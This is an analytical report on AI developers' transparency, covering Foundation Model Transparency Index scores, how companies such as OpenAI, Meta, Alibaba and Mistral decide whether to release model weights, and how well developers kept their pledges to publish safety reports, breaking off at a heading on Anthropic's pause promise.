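OpenAI, Anthropic and a few of their competitors have grown faster than almost any companies in history. If growth makes AI developers secretive, they should now publish less than they used to. The best available counts show an overall decline, but a smaller one than headlines suggest. They also show that the leading developers reveal very little about how they build their models, although they publish more about safety than most of their competitors.

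### How the Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, came out in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. It gives each company one point for every "yes" on 100 indicators. In the latest edition, 34 of these concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. One of them is whether the company discloses how much computing power it used for the final training run. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 concern what happens after its release.

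The researchers score one flagship model per company. Two of them judge each indicator separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 judgements and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then sees its provisional score and can supply more information, which raised the average score by almost ten points that year.

A high score therefore depends partly on how much effort a company puts into the index. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the index's history, and nearly all its answers followed the format of examples the researchers had supplied. The Stanford centre that runs the index has partnerships with IBM and Google, but Wan and colleagues say these did not affect the scores.

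The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. The 2025 scores are for models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which the companies have since replaced.

The rise in 2024 came largely from a change of method. The researchers had searched for public information themselves for the first edition, but for the second they asked each company to report on the same indicators. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, calculated that information companies newly disclosed during this process added 14.2 points to the average score. AI21 Labs and Writer, for instance, disclosed the carbon emissions from training their models. The public gained from these disclosures, but they also suggest that companies had not disclosed some information before simply because nobody had asked for it.

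### Why the 17-point fall is misleading

Nine companies have scores for both 2024 and 2025, and six of them also have one for 2023:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
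| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |

The average score for all nine companies fell six points, from 55 to 49. Wan and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral), by an average of 15.5 points. Their list makes the overall decline look steeper than it was because it leaves out a smaller fall at AI21 Labs and large rises at IBM and Writer.

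Most of the 17-point fall in the overall average came from changes in which companies the index covered. The five that dropped out after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four that joined in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

Anthropic and Mistral also stopped filing their own reports. Companies that filed a report in 2025 averaged 54 on the index, and those that didn't averaged 25. Some of this gap is real, because on six indicators that anyone could check from public material, such as whether the weights are available, companies that filed averaged 4.6 and the others 3.5. But the gap on those six is proportionally much smaller than on the whole index, so filing a report probably raises a company's score. Among the seven companies that filed in both years, the average fell only from 56 to 54, although five of the seven lost points.

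Even that small fall may not reflect less disclosure, because the researchers rewrote the test. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were adapted from old ones. Some points became harder to earn. For example, a company could once earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Other points became easier. A company that relies on a supplier for its energy figures can now earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier.

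Companies' willingness to take part has fallen more clearly than their scores. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies asked to file a report in 2024 agreed, but only 30% did in 2025. Microsoft, which had filed in 2024, declined in 2025. One company said its staff were too busy, and another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a company that sells to other businesses. However, the group of companies asked was somewhat different each year, and none of them had promised to keep taking part.

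### What companies stopped disclosing

Better evidence of a decline comes from cases in which a company stopped publishing something it had published before:

- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024, but named nobody in 2025.
- Meta had said that it trained its model on 16,000 chips of a particular type. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours of use, but not the number of chips.
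- AI21 Labs had put the size of its training data at 1.2 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), and later gave no figure.
- Amazon had promised to notify customers of new versions of its model and give them time to switch. In 2025 it told the researchers that it did not publish its rules on new versions.

Meta also stopped describing which behaviours it restricts in its models, and it released Llama 4 without a technical report. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card described how human reviewers and automated systems caught misuse, and when the company would warn, suspend or ban a user. The o3 system card includes much less detail about this.

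Wan and colleagues offer these cases as examples, not a full count, so the cases don't show whether companies stopped disclosing more than they started to disclose. Each comparison also involves two different models. Mistral, for example, lost the point for open weights because its flagship had changed from Mistral 7B, which anyone could download, to Medium 3, which was closed. Amazon had promised to tell customers about new versions, but the other companies do not seem to have promised to keep publishing these details, so most of these changes reduced openness without breaking a promise.

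The companies' scores only partly fit the idea that growth causes secrecy. Of the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI were the most open in 2023 and the least open in 2025. OpenAI had come to dominate its market with ChatGPT, so its decline fits the idea. But Anthropic also grew enormously, and its score rose from 36 to 46. That rise can't be due to Anthropic writing its own report, because the researchers gathered its evidence in both years. Mistral lost the most points, though it never led the field. The title of Stanford HAI's announcement, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), therefore fits Meta and OpenAI but not IBM, or Anthropic since 2023.

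### Do bigger companies disclose less?

Wan and colleagues also compared six established technology firms with seven start-ups. They report averages of 46.4 for the established firms and 35.6 for the start-ups, but the scores they published average 41.0 and 40.4. Without IBM, the established firms average 30.2, so the result depends on one company and is weak evidence about the effect of size. The grouping also reflects power poorly, since OpenAI, then the most valuable private company in the world, counts as a start-up, while xAI counts as established because it had absorbed the social network X.

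A more relevant comparison is between the technical leaders and everyone else. In 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged 40.7, and so did the other ten companies. But these equal averages hide large differences between topics, as the share of available points that each group earned shows:

| Topic | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Other ten companies | The others without IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
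| Computing power used | 4% | 32% | 25% |
| Basic facts about the model, such as its size and design | 8% | 48% | 42% |
| How the company acquired its data | 22% | 33% | 26% |
| Risks | 47% | 28% | 20% |
| Safety measures in the model | 67% | 28% | 22% |
| Monitoring after release | 57% | 39% | 32% |

This is roughly what one would expect if companies withhold information because disclosing it would hurt them. A competitor could learn something from the size of a leading model and the computing power behind it, but would gain much less from a list of the leader's safety measures. Writer earned almost half the points for computing power in the last column, but the other eight companies still scored 15%, well above the leaders' 4%.

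The companies' explanations support this interpretation. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary and kept private "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google said that figures for computing power could give competitors an idea of its methods and, combined with other details, might help "bad actors" reverse-engineer its model.

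Security may be part of the reason, but it explains the pattern less well. Anthropic and Google both earned the point for disclosing how they protect their models from theft, though one might expect a company worried mainly about attackers to be most guarded about its defences. Copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, could plausibly explain secrecy about training data, but not why the leaders are even more secretive about computing power.

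DeepSeek, a Chinese challenger, had almost the opposite profile. It earned 44% of the points for computing power, more than any company except IBM and Writer, and 75% of those for basic facts about the model, but none for monitoring after release. A challenger can win respect and users by showing how it built a good model cheaply, and it has less of a lead to protect.

Other challengers don't fit this pattern. Mistral and Midjourney earned no points for data, computing power or anything else that goes into a model, and xAI earned at most three out of 34. All three companies trailed the leaders and were even less open overall. Being behind may give a company a reason to be open, but that reason isn't always enough.

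The type of customer a company serves predicts its score better than its size does. The four developers that sell mainly to other businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) averaged 68, compared with about 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers and 22.5 for the two that serve mainly consumers. Part of the gap arises because all four filed their own reports, but Google, Meta and OpenAI did too and averaged only 36. Without IBM, the business suppliers still averaged 59. A bank that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has good reason to ask about training data and tests, whereas few home users would choose a different chatbot because of its data sources.

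The figure for business suppliers probably overstates their openness, since some that were less keen on disclosure refused to take part. IBM and Writer also had less to lose from disclosure than the leaders, which were investing far more in their models. IBM put the total cost of its Granite model at about $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its own at $7 million to $8 million.

An index that covers more than large companies shows a similar pattern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes an openness index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, in which only two models earned any points for disclosing their main training data. Both came from developers without a large commercial lead to defend: Olmo 3 from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and K2 Think from a university in Abu Dhabi.

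Companies also reveal little about how people use their models. No developer in the 2025 Transparency Index gave detailed statistics on the use of its flagship model, although Anthropic had published an analysis of a million conversations. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and campaigners together, now tracks such disclosures separately. Its 2026 review of 13 developers used more than 150 sources and covered usage, research on social effects, and reports of incidents and policy violations, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and found that most developers shared little about safety, evaluations or effects on society.

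### Why OpenAI leads one ranking and IBM the other

Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the commitments they had made to the White House, and the most powerful AI developers did best. OpenAI scored 83.3%, Anthropic 80%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%. These four, Amazon and Meta were then the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers. The six averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. IBM, which later ranked first in the Transparency Index, scored only 53.3%.

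The rankings differ so much mainly because they measure different things. The White House commitments cover safety tests, security, watermarks and research on risks, and none requires a company to publish its training data or computing power. Scoring companies on these commitments therefore favours those that are open about safety, as the leaders are, and gives no credit for most of what IBM discloses about how it builds its models. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which also serves as advertising.

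The leaders may also have promised things they were already doing. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 had an average score of 69.0%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the researchers scored them, so a lack of time probably doesn't explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing practices better. Some later signatories, such as Palantir and Salesforce, were in a different business, and promises about guarding model weights have little relevance to a company that mostly uses other people's models.

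These scores count against the idea that powerful companies disclose less about everything, although they come from a single date. They are also less reliable than the Transparency Index scores, because two researchers working separately agreed on only 75.6% of their judgements.

By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 signatories had published nothing that earned a point for protecting their model weights. In the 2025 Transparency Index, eight of 13 companies disclosed measures to protect theirs, some for the first time in response to the index. The two groups of companies overlap only partly, but these results are another sign that developers sometimes disclose more when researchers ask a specific question and publish the answers.

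### Research papers and system cards

One of the biggest reductions in disclosure came seven months before the first Transparency Index, so the index's scores don't reflect it. In 2020, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the mix of its training data and the computing power used to train it. In March 2023, four months after launching ChatGPT, the company published a report of about 100 pages on GPT-4 that gave none of these. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

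Google became more secretive at about the same time. In 2022 it disclosed that its PaLM model had 540 billion parameters, but in May 2023 it withheld the size of PaLM 2. Google was then trying to catch up with OpenAI, which had just taken the lead in chatbots, so gaining a lead was probably not the main cause of secrecy. The rivalry more likely made both companies fear helping a competitor.

Google's openness had also helped a competitor, since OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former researchers described a stricter review process, including a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One said they couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now. DeepMind replied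 that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

This testimony comes from a few insiders, and there is no public count of the papers DeepMind delayed or blocked. A count of published papers wouldn't show whether DeepMind discloses less, because a laboratory could publish more each year while withholding the few papers that would help its competitors most.

A longer system card can still leave out what outsiders most want to know. Anthropic's ran to 43 pages for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and about 120 for Claude 4 that May, and much of the added length covered tests of how the model behaves. Yet Anthropic still said very little about how it had made the model, and Claude 4 earned no points in the Transparency Index for disclosing computing power or the size and make-up of its training data.

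Even the safety results in these documents are hard for outsiders to check. Only four of the 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their flagship model's risks before release and published the results at release. Of those, only IBM also published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests.

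## Does the release of AI model weights follow a company's competitive position?

Outsiders can check whether a company has released a model's weights by trying to download them, which is easier than judging how transparent the company is overall. Releasing weights also gives up more of a leader's advantage than publishing a research paper, because competitors get the finished product. If competitive position determines whether companies release weights, they would do so while they trail, stop once they lead and start again if they fall behind.

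Artificial Analysis ranks recent models with its Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of economically useful tasks. OpenAI's first years had no general-purpose models to rank, so the best guide to its competitive position then is what its founders thought of their chances.

### OpenAI planned to become less open

When OpenAI started in December 2015, Higginbotham (2015) reported in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* that OpenAI would make any advances publicly available. OpenAI's own statement was more cautious, promising that it would share patents but only that it would encourage publication. Three weeks later, on 2 January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to fellow co-founder Elon Musk that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer. He explained that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI and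 that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied, "Yup."

OpenAI (2024) quoted this exchange while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, but cut the end of Sutskever's sentence. VentureBeat gives the missing words, in which he called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Help with recruitment is the kind of early benefit that the theory of time inconsistency predicts. In the theory, a sincere promiser's incentives change later, but within a month of OpenAI's founding Sutskever already expected the retreat.

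His reason was also partly safety. He worried that if AI began improving very fast, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough computers. OpenAI made a similar point publicly in its April 2018 charter, predicting that "safety and security concerns" would reduce its publishing. Willison found that OpenAI also dropped the aim of building AI "as part of a larger community" from its tax filing for that year.

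OpenAI had no lead to protect in 2018. That February, Musk forwarded the founders an email arguing that only Tesla's money could give them a chance of matching Google, and that the chance would still be small. He soon left, telling them their probability of success was zero. In 2017 the founders had already concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, so the prospect of needing investors explains the change better than a competitive lead does.

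In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because it feared that people would use it for spam and fake news. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers had published a replica. Security concerns explain this sequence well, since OpenAI released the full model when it seemed less dangerous and withholding it no longer protected anyone.

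OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, by far the strongest language model when it came out in 2020, but never released its weights. The company said that sales would pay for its research, and that it could stop misuse more easily if the model stayed on its own computers. When it later withheld even the size of GPT-4, it cited both competition and safety, and Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at that point.

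OpenAI became slightly more open when its lead shrank. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a free model that rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning model. Days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source, and predicted that it would keep a smaller lead than before. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a much stronger model, but did not release its weights.

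### What the Musk lawsuit settled

Musk sued again in August 2024, arguing that Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had used his $38 million in donations to turn a charity into a company and enrich themselves. In May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (Fortune, 2026).

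The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026). Even a ruling on his claims might not settle much about openness, because the claims concerned what OpenAI owed a charity and its donor, while the founding statement addressed the public.

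At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told jurors that there was no record of any promise to Musk to "open-source everything", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) paraphrased him. That seems right, and Musk's "Yup" makes it hard for him to say he was misled. But OpenAI's original certificate of incorporation did say that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". According to KTVU's *Live updates*, OpenAI argued in closing that it had publicly removed the open-source aim in 2022 so as not to speed up its competitors. This is thin evidence, because it is a reporter's summary of a lawyer's speech, but if it is accurate, OpenAI gave a jury the same motive that the theory predicts for a leader.

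### Meta closed while it was behind

Meta released its first Llama model to researchers in February 2023, when it was well behind OpenAI, and someone leaked the weights publicly within weeks. That July, Meta let most businesses use Llama 2 for free. In a July 2024 essay, Mark Zuckerberg argued that openness did Meta little harm because it didn't sell access to its models, and because competition was so close that releasing one gave away no great advantage. Both arguments depend on Meta's circumstances, though the essay reads as a case for open source in general. The first would fail if Meta started selling access, and the second if it pulled far ahead.

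Meta never pulled far ahead. Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025, and three months later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Its next model, Muse Spark, was closed. *Life After Llama*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that it led on some health and image tests but fell short at coding and at agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out by itself. Meta then went back and forth for the rest of 2026:

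| Date in 2026 | Model | What Meta did with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Kept them closed |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Kept them closed |
| Early August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Promised them on 10 August, released them on 15 October |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, a small model | Released them at launch |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Had not decided at launch |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Kept them closed |

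The August pledge came with a 6,500-word essay in which Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggests that Meta may have been trying to regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. That would fit the thesis that a company's competitive position influences whether it releases model weights.

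When Meta pledged to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the model was its best on the market. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the weights would follow "in the next few weeks", but they took more than nine. By then Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.3, and Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that the company had not decided whether to open it. Three days before releasing the 1.2 weights, Meta also launched Muse Wonder, which it offers through a paid developer interface and its coding tool (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026).

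*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) describes Muse Wonder as closed and, on traditional benchmarks, ranks the Wonder models behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and about level with the best from OpenAI and Google. Meta thus kept its promise late, with a model that was no longer its best. It had promised Muse Spark 1.2 specifically, so it could keep later models closed without breaking that promise.

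The release was still valuable. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model runs on two desktop computers, so users can keep running it without Meta's permission. Lambert places it behind two Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, but well ahead of any earlier American one. Riley's *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026) reports that it scored 76.4 on a coding test, compared with 85 for Kimi K3. On a test of using software tools, it beat every rival Meta listed.

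Meta's licence requires a company that sells the model as a hosted service to get a separate agreement once its revenue passes $20 million. Riley reports this as a yearly threshold, and Lambert as a monthly one. Like the licences that Elastic and Redis adopted, this requirement mainly restricts competitors. Meta also bans military uses and requires products built on the model to display its name, though Lambert says almost nobody complied with a similar rule for Llama.

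Competitive position explains Meta's conduct from August to October quite well, but not its decision to close its model in April, when it was behind. Money explains that decision better, because Meta was building a business selling access to its models, and Zuckerberg's main argument of 2024 no longer applied.

### Alibaba, and the question of which race counts

Alibaba became one of the most popular open-weight developers by releasing many small models in its Qwen series. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, other developers have built more models on Qwen than on Google's and Meta's models combined, according to a *South China Morning Post* report relayed by Hwang in the Korean news site DigitalToday. In September 2025 Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its first trillion-parameter model. It had also kept Qwen2.5-Max closed that January, so the decision was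 less of a reversal than it seemed.

In the spring of 2026 Alibaba launched three closed models in a week. One was Qwen3.5-Omni, which handles text, sound, images and video. Its predecessor had been open. Alibaba's cloud business pointed to low download figures for the Omni series. Low demand may explain why Alibaba didn't hurry to release that model's weights, but it can't explain why the company also kept its new coding model closed. Chujie Zheng, a Qwen researcher, wrote that building a state-of-the-art flagship always came first, and that releasing smaller, less competitive models was not particularly urgent.

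Soon afterwards Alibaba released another closed flagship, Qwen3.7-Max, which was then the best Chinese model on the Intelligence Index. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, also from DeepLearning.AI, ranks it fifth or seventh in the world, depending on which settings of rival models one counts. Alibaba had also begun charging for its coding tool, while two smaller Qwen3.6 models stayed free to download. DeepLearning.AI concludes that the company valued revenue from its best models more than wide use.

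Alibaba then resumed releasing model weights. By October 2026 Riley counted Qwen3.8 among the Chinese open models, and it beat Muse Spark Open on the coding test. Whether this supports the thesis depends on how one describes Alibaba's competitive position. Kimi K3, released in July, outscored Qwen3.8 on the same test, so Alibaba may have been responding to the loss of its lead in China. But Qwen3.8 was still one of the strongest open models in the world, and a company that had closed its models to protect a lead should have been reluctant to release the weights.

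The earlier closures are ambiguous in the same way. Qwen3.7-Max outperformed other Chinese models but trailed several American ones. Alibaba's decision to withhold its weights therefore fits the thesis if its rivals are Chinese and contradicts it if they are American. A researcher can make almost any release decision fit the thesis by choosing the rivals afterwards, so a fair test must choose them in advance. They should probably be the companies that customers choose between. For Alibaba's cloud business, those are largely Chinese, which slightly favours the thesis.

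### Developers that stayed open

DeepSeek is the best counterexample. Its R1 model made it world-famous in January 2025 and gave it far more to protect, but it kept releasing its main models. In a 2024 interview, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, argued that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage and that openness helps attract talented people. Sutskever had also noted that openness helps recruitment, but Liang was still acting on that view after his company had succeeded. DeepSeek also grew out of a hedge fund that paid for its research, so it had less need to sell access. But it has never led the American companies for long, so nobody knows whether it would stay open if it had a clear lead.

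Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, at first acted as the thesis predicts. It kept its early models closed while its chatbot was one of the most popular in China. DeepSeek's chatbot then overtook it, and in July 2025 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2. The thesis also predicts that Moonshot would stop releasing weights once it recovered, but it hasn't done so. It released Kimi K3 a year later, and in October Lambert still ranked that model among the strongest open ones anywhere. The company has looked for other ways to earn money from its weights, and Lambert reports that several open-weight developers now use their licences to claim a share of what hosting companies earn.

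Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, seemed ready to stop releasing open models. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, told investors in 2026 that it no longer needed open source to win recognition abroad, and that customers who had planned to run its models themselves were moving to its paid service. This closely matches Riehle's argument that software vendors abandon open source when they need its goodwill less. Yet Zhipu released GLM 5.3 as an open model on 18 August. Needing less goodwill evidently wasn't enough to make the company give up openness, perhaps because its Chinese rivals were still giving their models away.

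Mistral has changed course on releasing its model weights several times without ever leading. The French company began in 2023 by letting anyone download its models. In February 2024 it kept Mistral Large closed and announced a partnership with Microsoft the same day. After more closed models, it released the weights of Large 3 in December 2025. In October 2026 it announced Large 4 before the weights were available, as Lambert notes. Mistral was trailing both when it closed its models and when it reopened them, so its rank can't explain both decisions. But the competition had changed by late 2025, when customers could download excellent Chinese models for free. That must have made it harder to charge for a closed model that was no better.

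Anthropic has never released the weights of a Claude model, even in its first years, when it was a small start-up far behind OpenAI. It has always given the risk of misuse as its reason. This consistency is evidence that some companies withhold weights because of their beliefs about safety, or at least that being a challenger doesn't lead every company to release its weights.

### Safety, money and national rivalry

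Safety findings affect how companies release weights. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that they stayed below its threshold for high risk. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because a downloaded model lacks the filters on Meta's own services. Lambert estimates that this training lowered the model's score on the Intelligence Index by only about one point. If Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April mainly because of the danger of misuse, a modest amount of extra work seems to have been enough to address that danger.

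Meta's choice of which model to release doesn't show whether safety or competition motivated it. Stronger Chinese models were already free to download, so the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 gave attackers and competitors little that was new. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, called Muse Spark 1.3 better than any Chinese model of the time, so a company worried about either attackers or rivals would have hesitated to release it. The two motives could be distinguished if a company kept a model closed after someone else had released an equally dangerous one, or released a dangerous model that had no commercial value.

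Revenue explains more of the decisions than safety does. Meta, Alibaba and Mistral all withheld the weights of some models as they tried to earn more from them, regardless of their market position. A company that trails the leaders can also have a high disclosure cost, as in the worked example, if its paying customers would leave for a cheaper host once the weights were free.

Government policy has had limited influence on whether companies release their weights. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not models that carry "systemic risk". Constantin points out that the most advanced models fall into that category, so a company can gain little under the Act by opening its flagship. In the United States, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, and OpenAI released gpt-oss less than two weeks later, but Altman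 had announced the project months before the plan.

National rivalry matters more, partly because it creates a separate market. Zuckerberg wants American open models to be the best in the world, and has asked Washington to remove obstacles to building them. This argument helps Meta politically, and Meta also stands to gain commercially. Lambert finds that Western open models get far more use than Chinese ones of similar size and ability. He calculates that without Muse Spark Open and another new American model, more than 20 Chinese open models would have outranked the best Western one. Meta could therefore be a challenger among open models in the same week that it joined the leaders among closed ones. Amazon was in a similar position when it opened its copy of Elasticsearch.

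### Opening a model once its successor exists

Muse Spark 1.2 belongs to a wider pattern in which companies give away a model after building a better one. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a variant, designed for release but launched just before a stronger closed model. In February 2025, Musk said his AI company, xAI, would open each version of its model, Grok, once the next was fully out. xAI published the weights of Grok 2 that August, a year after launching it and after both Grok 3 and Grok 4 had come out. OpenAI lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that if Musk had truly believed in a non-profit, open-source approach, he would have started xAI that way.

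The worked example of the disclosure threshold explains this pattern. In it, a leader with captive users disclosed three times as often once its disclosure cost halved. Similarly, releasing an old model does a company less harm once it has a better one, because competitors gain less from copying the old one. The company releases the old model even though it hasn't lost its lead or become more open in its attitudes.

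The gap between a company's best model and the best one it lets people download is a better test of the thesis than the number of models it releases, because a company can release more and more old models as it pulls further ahead. Meta had no gap in July 2024, when it let people download its strongest model. In October 2026 the gap was at least two releases, although Meta had just published its most capable open model. Such a release still helps outsiders who want to study or modify a powerful AI system, but they can't use it to inspect the model that Meta's paying customers now use.

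Measured this way, the histories support only a modest version of the claim. OpenAI's gap opened when it took the lead in language models, and Moonshot's closed after it lost ground. But Meta and Mistral opened gaps while trailing, and DeepSeek didn't open one after its great success. Google's silence about PaLM 2 in 2023 suggests that it became more secretive just after OpenAI overtook it. The cases are also less independent than they appear, because the companies react to one another. DeepSeek's R1, for example, contributed to the decisions of OpenAI and Moonshot, and probably to Mistral's.

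A company's competitive position seems to affect which model's weights it releases, and how late, more than whether it releases any. The best test of the thesis would be a company that led the world with a closed model, fell behind a closed rival, and then released the weights of its best current model, but the histories include no such case.

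## What has become of AI developers' safety disclosure pledges?

AI developers rarely promise to release a particular model's weights, but the largest of them have promised in writing to publish safety reports, so anyone can check whether they did. They have published most of these reports, though some came weeks late. They have been much worse at keeping their promises to stop work on a model that became too dangerous.

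### What the companies signed

The main American text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), in which seven companies promised to publish a report on every significant new model they released to the public. Each report was to cover safety tests, the model's serious limitations, its effects on society and the results of red-teaming. A company could leave out results on dangerous abilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

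The text sets no deadline, so a report published a year after the model would arguably satisfy it. It also covers only public releases. A company need not report on a model it keeps for its own staff or offers to a few approved customers.

The promise covers only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier," which can be read in two ways. If "current" means July 2023, the promise covers almost every leading model released since. If the frontier moves as new models come out, a company has to report only when its model surpasses all others. Under the second reading, the leading company would have to disclose the most, and it usually has the most to lose by doing so.

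In May 2024, 16 companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and elsewhere signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the UK government, they agreed that in the extreme case they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks, which are rules for testing models for dangerous abilities and how to act on the results. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives the deadline for publishing them as the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

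The Seoul signatories also promised "public transparency", with exceptions. Nolan and Kahn (2025) quote the wording in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Companies may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal "sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", though they should still share the details with their home governments. Each company weighs the harm to its business against the benefit to society, and the commercial value of what it knows rises with its lead and revenue. The commercial exception therefore covers more as the company grows, and the promise can weaken even if its wording stays the same, much as Facebook's promise of binding votes did when its user numbers rose.

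Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had published frameworks by the Paris summit. Zhipu had also signed at Seoul, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 2026, found that it still had no published framework. The index also urged Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one. Contrary to the thesis, the leaders did better on this pledge than at least one company that trailed them, though leaders can more easily spare the staff to write a framework.

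### Google's late report

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and said that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The White House promise therefore applied to it on either reading of "current", yet Google published no safety report at launch. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn noted that the report was still missing a week later.

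Google also argued that the March release was experimental and that a report would follow once the model was generally available. But the company had already opened the model to ordinary users of its chatbot, and the experimental label did not reduce the risks they faced. Google published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch, and a longer report later.

The White House text has no deadline, so Google can say it kept that promise. Its position on the Seoul text is weaker, because signatories agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders help assess their models. Google had given earlier Gemini models to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, but when Nolan and Kahn asked whether British or American testers had examined this one, Google did not say. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter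 accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

In November 2025 Google released its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, with a model card and a separate report on tests under its safety framework. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor were both at or near the top of public rankings at release, so Google's competitive position can't explain why only the earlier report was late. Haste seems a more likely cause of that delay, and the bad publicity may have helped prevent another.

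Other developers had similar lapses that spring. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing its system card, and released GPT-4.1 without one. Critics complained that Meta's safety report on Llama 4 was short and lacked detail. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first had grown. The government had also changed. President Biden's administration had collected the voluntary pledges, but the new Trump administration had rescinded his executive order on AI and promised lighter regulation.

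### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

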